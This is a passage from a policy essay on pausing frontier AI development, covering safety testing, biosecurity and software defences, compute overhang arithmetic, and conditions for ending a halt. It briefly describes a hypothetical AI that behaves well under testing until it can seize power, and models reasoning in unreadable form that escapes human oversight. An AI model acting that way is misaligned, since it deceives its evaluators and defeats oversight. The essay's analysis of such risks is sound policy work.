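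Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people smarter and let them solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, because someone must develop the techniques, produce the people, and then wait for them to do the work. Copying a human brain in software might be faster in the end, since the copies could run at computer speed. But he thinks the technology is far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. By the earlier arithmetic, a cap on training runs alone would not hold long enough.

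### Tests that show when a step is safe

Regulators need a way to measure a new system's danger before they can approve it, and they don't yet have one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed US federal framework, notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, self-improvement, or even cyber and biological capability. The framework leaves CAISI to develop these methods later, together with the companies whose systems it will measure.

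A few years would help with this, because scientists need time to compare methods and agree on standards. The extra time is less useful for simply running more tests. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in situations like those tested is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million times, they need about 3 million tests, which a large data centre could run quickly.

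However, the result applies only to situations like those in the tests. A system that behaves well until it has a real chance to seize power would pass all 3 million tests. To rule that out, researchers have to understand why the system acts as it does, and nobody can promise they will within five years or even twenty.

### Defences, and the case for adapting

Some people would put most of the effort into preparing for dangerous abilities because they don't believe anyone can withhold those abilities for long. Falling training costs partly support this view. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $700,000 in six years, even at today's chip prices. By then, society needs to be able to cope with what the resulting model can do.

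*Radical Optionality* mentions one version of this view, the "defensive acceleration" of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He hopes to avoid a closed, centralised future by speeding up technologies that protect people. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for a government-wide plan to make society more resilient, and the Institute for Progress wants a strategy for automated AI research that speeds up defensive uses.

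A delay would help biosecurity a lot, because much of the work is physical. Governments could use the time to stockpile masks, build vaccine factories, improve the air in public buildings and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In 2020 it took about eleven months from the publication of the coronavirus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, and that was exceptionally fast. But a delay alone won't make every DNA supplier screen its orders, and an attacker may need only one that refuses.

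Software also takes years to secure. Google began writing more of Android's new code in safer programming languages, and the share of Android's security flaws caused by memory errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. AI systems that find and repair flaws could speed this up, but a hospital with old equipment still needs the money and staff to replace it.

Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour attack so strongly that defence may never be practical. Even where defenders would win eventually, as they might in software, attackers may get capable AI before anyone has secured the important systems. Superintelligence could also invent new kinds of weapon, such as advanced nanotechnology or methods of psychological manipulation. MIRI thinks it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be catastrophic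 and too hard to defend against.

This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation alone. Another is that no defence against human misuse would stop a misaligned superintelligence. But the point about software also supports adapting during a delay. If defenders need four years to secure a power grid and attackers will have the necessary AI in one, a three-year delay gives the defenders enough time. Governments should therefore withhold abilities longest when no defence against them is in sight, and use the time to prepare for the rest.

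### Jobs and the sharing of benefits

Plan A would address unemployment with a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, governments would slow automation by limiting how fast companies could deploy new computing power and robots. They would auction permits for this limited capacity and pay out the proceeds as the dividend.

Such institutions take years to build. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund and received their first dividend in 1982. A delay would give governments time to collect data on lost jobs, try out payments and settle who is entitled to them.

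A halt at today's level of AI would not bring the growth that could fund large public payments, though it would also put fewer people out of work. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 trillion, more than a tenth of the country's present output. In Plan A's scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, so after three years the same payment would take less than 2 per cent of output.

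Carlsmith warns that this general kind of preparation has no obvious end point, which makes it harder to say when a country is ready. Political conditions can also get worse during a pause. A government that spends five years gathering control over AI may be less willing to share the benefits at the end than at the start.

### Conditions for lifting the restraint

The three main accounts of how restraint should end differ in how much people must know before development resumes.

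| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| How development resumes | After a long halt, once leaders judge the conditions satisfied | By approved steps, with a long stop at a high level | By approved steps, with restraint continuing at each one |
| Main evidence | A years-long record of solved alignment problems and a consensus on methods | Open research and a safety case for each step | A safety case that satisfies a standard for that step |
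| Other conditions | Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models; a globally monitored project | Working verification and a credible response to cheating | The benefit of waiting still exceeds its cost |
| If outside projects catch up | Leaders weigh the danger of a secret project against that of ending the agreement | Approved AI is meant to stay ahead of them | The standard may loosen |

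Scher and colleagues say the details of their list remain open and that leaders may add conditions on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical stability. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

A weakness of their central condition is that researchers would build up their record of solved problems on models below the dangerous level, where, by MIRI's own argument, the hardest problems don't appear. An honest scientist could therefore accept the whole record and still doubt that the methods would work on superintelligence. The last item on the list, a monitored global project that proceeds with due caution, suggests that MIRI too expects development to resume gradually.

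Plan A would let people gather evidence from stronger systems as they went. But according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan assumes that in about ten years someone could assemble enough computing power without inspectors being able to track it, so its stops can't last indefinitely.

Each approval is also a chance to make a mistake. If a regulator has a 2 per cent chance of approving a fatal system at each of ten steps, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 per cent. Zvi notes that Plan A considers a scenario in which regulators approve a flawed safety case. Small steps are safer than large ones only if people learn enough from each to lower the risk of the next.

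Carlsmith's standards depend on what outsiders are doing. Suppose the next step carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe today, and another year of safety work would cut it to 6 per cent. A careless outside project might take the same step first, with a 50 per cent risk. If p is the chance that it does so within the year, the risk from waiting is 0.5p + 0.06(1 − p). Waiting is safer if p is below about 9 per cent, assuming that whoever takes the step first removes the danger from the other.

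If a further year would then cut the risk only from 6 to 5 per cent, waiting again makes sense only when p is below about 2 per cent. The standard therefore becomes easier to meet as safety work slows or outsiders catch up. This is reasonable in theory but dangerous in practice, because a company that wants permission to proceed can always claim that a secret rival is close. Regulators would need their own intelligence about outside projects, and should publish as much of it as they safely can.

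### Who decides, and what would satisfy them

Most stepwise proposals rely on a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer has to state its assumptions so that critics can challenge each one.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) outlines how a single large project could use safety cases. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever training compute passed a threshold, and whenever they noticed a worrying new ability. At set checkpoints, work could continue only with a safety case. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts could make decisions that bind the project.

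These arrangements are useful only if the judges don't gain from saying yes, and there is no neutral judge between the United States and China. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a case from Plan A's scenario in which a Chinese company gets interesting early results in 2031 on continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning as it works. The plan gives the two governments no agreed way to decide whether to forbid it.

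The evidence needed to end a halt also depends on who is judging. Soares would probably want a theory that explains why a superintelligence would stay safe, while an investor might settle for two years without a serious incident. If governments wait until the end of a halt to choose between such standards, each side will favour the standard that supports the answer it already wants. Before the halt begins, governments could ask well-known sceptics and optimists to write down what results would change their minds. Some would name results that nobody could produce, and it would be better to learn that early.

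### Overhang

The longer a halt on training lasts, the larger the jump in effective compute can be when it ends. Suppose training stops for three years while the largest clusters grow 2.5x a year and training methods become 3x as efficient each year. The clusters would then be about 16 times as large and the methods 27 times as efficient, so the first training run after the halt could use about 420 times as much effective compute as the last one before it.

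On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, this equals nearly two years of progress in a single model, measured at the former pace. The model could handle tasks roughly 40 times as long, about two months of work instead of one working day.

With the same growth and no halt, developers would have reached the same level on the same date, but in yearly steps of 7.5x, with models along the way that people could study and adapt to. An overhang therefore removes the warning that smaller steps provide, but it doesn't make a halt worse than useless, because safety researchers have still had three more years.

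The estimate of 420x may also be too high. Some methods can't be discovered or tested without large training runs, so efficiency would probably grow more slowly during a halt. Investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could train with them. Governments could reduce the jump further by limiting chips or research. In the table, research rules make the efficiency of methods double a third as often as usual.

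| What governments restrict for three years | Growth of the largest clusters | Gain in efficiency | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 16x | 27x | About 420x |
| Training and research on methods | 16x | 3x | About 47x |
| Training and chip production | None | 27x | 27x |
| All of these | None | 3x | 3x |

Limiting chip production does more here than restricting research, and inspectors can check it more easily. Requiring that new chips be used only for inference would have a similar effect on training.

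Lifting the limits gradually spreads the jump out but doesn't shrink it. Larger clusters and better methods keep raising the effective compute developers could use by 7.5x a year, so the gap between what is possible and what is permitted widens if the regulator allows slower growth than that. Even if permitted effective compute grew 20x a year, faster than the 15x assumed for the period before the halt, the gap would take about six years to close. With chip production still limited, permitted growth of 7.5x a year would close the smaller 27x gap in less than four years. Until the gap closes, anyone who breaks the rules can make the whole jump at once.

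Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A, calls this accumulated material "dry tinder". He worries about both how fast a runaway improvement would be and how many companies and countries would have enough chips and methods to start one. How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would be without the plan. If it would kill everyone with 99 per cent probability anyway, making it a hundred times faster changes little. But if the risk was only 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented runaway improvement, Plan A's data centres could create the danger the plan is meant to avoid.

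His estimate that a collapse in 2040 would make the process about 600 times as fast is probably too high. A commenter on Forethought's post objects that some research steps have to happen one after another. If each experiment takes a week, ten experiments that each build on the last take ten weeks, however many chips are available.

Plan A's main answer is the threat to destroy the data centres if the deal fails. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts in a supplement that more chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. He defends building them only if fast growth brings large benefits, such as staying ahead of secret projects, and if verification and the threat of destruction are both reliable. The case for building early is weak by this standard, because nobody has shown that either would work quickly enough.

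The paper has a better argument for chips. A very large model can be capable while reasoning in text that people can read. Developers who want the same ability from a fixed stock of chips may turn to models that reason in a form nobody can read. Davidson agrees that growth through compute is probably safer in this respect, though he still leans towards starting with better methods.

### Harms that restraint can do

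Carlsmith's main worry, the concentration of power, applies less within one country, because a national regulator can halt or approve AI development without owning any AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building them. Between countries, the lack of a neutral judge pushes governments towards a single joint project or towards letting one dominant country enforce the rules. Whoever controlled the world's computing power could then give it to allies and withhold it from opponents.

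Supporters of restraint answer that power will concentrate even without it. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. About ten models would then decide almost everything. *Plan A* would instead let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

The answer is persuasive about the danger of doing nothing, but it doesn't show that a new authority would be safe. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work public and giving their powers an expiry date. Governments should settle these limits before they hand over control of the chips, since the new authority would have little reason to accept them afterwards.

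Surveillance is easier to limit, because the amount needed depends on how long and strict a halt has to be. Inspecting data centres mostly affects companies. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident that nobody anywhere is secretly researching AI methods would require much more frightening surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already carry out extensive surveillance and inspect nuclear sites, but existing surveillance does little to prevent more of it. Accepting a shorter delay is a better reply. Carlsmith guesses that rules on compute alone, tightened as methods improve, could prevent a catastrophic system for at least a few years.

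Restraint could also leave an authoritarian state stronger. Davidson fears that Plan A would bring China nearly level with the United States, and that if the deal then collapsed, a single dictator might end up ruling the world. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship, but he would prefer a version that keeps the present balance of power.

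A badly designed halt may also turn the public against later and better ones. Public anger is now directed more at AI than at its regulation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had a lower net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. That anger could shift toward regulation if a halt cost people their savings and no disaster followed, because it would be hard to tell whether the halt had prevented a disaster or had been unnecessary. Governments could reduce this risk by starting with mild measures and publishing the evidence for each stricter one.

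The last danger is that a temporary pause never ends. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government shut down the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months. Within that time it decided to give up nuclear power altogether, and the last reactors closed in 2023. By contrast, the American government paused funding for certain experiments with dangerous viruses in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing such experiments.

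An AI pause could easily follow the German example. If the law required developers to prove that a system was safe, they might never be able to. Because of the overhang, each extra year would also make the eventual jump larger, giving officials another reason to wait. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

MIRI argues that leaders can shorten a long halt if they later find it unnecessary, but nobody could extend a short one after superintelligence had arrived. This justifies preparing for a long halt, but the German case shows that governments may not revisit a ban just because they can. An expiry date would force them to revisit it, but if the halt lapsed, the whole overhang would be released in one day. A safer rule would require governments to renew the halt about every two years. If they failed to agree, the limit would rise by one modest step and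 the inspections would continue.
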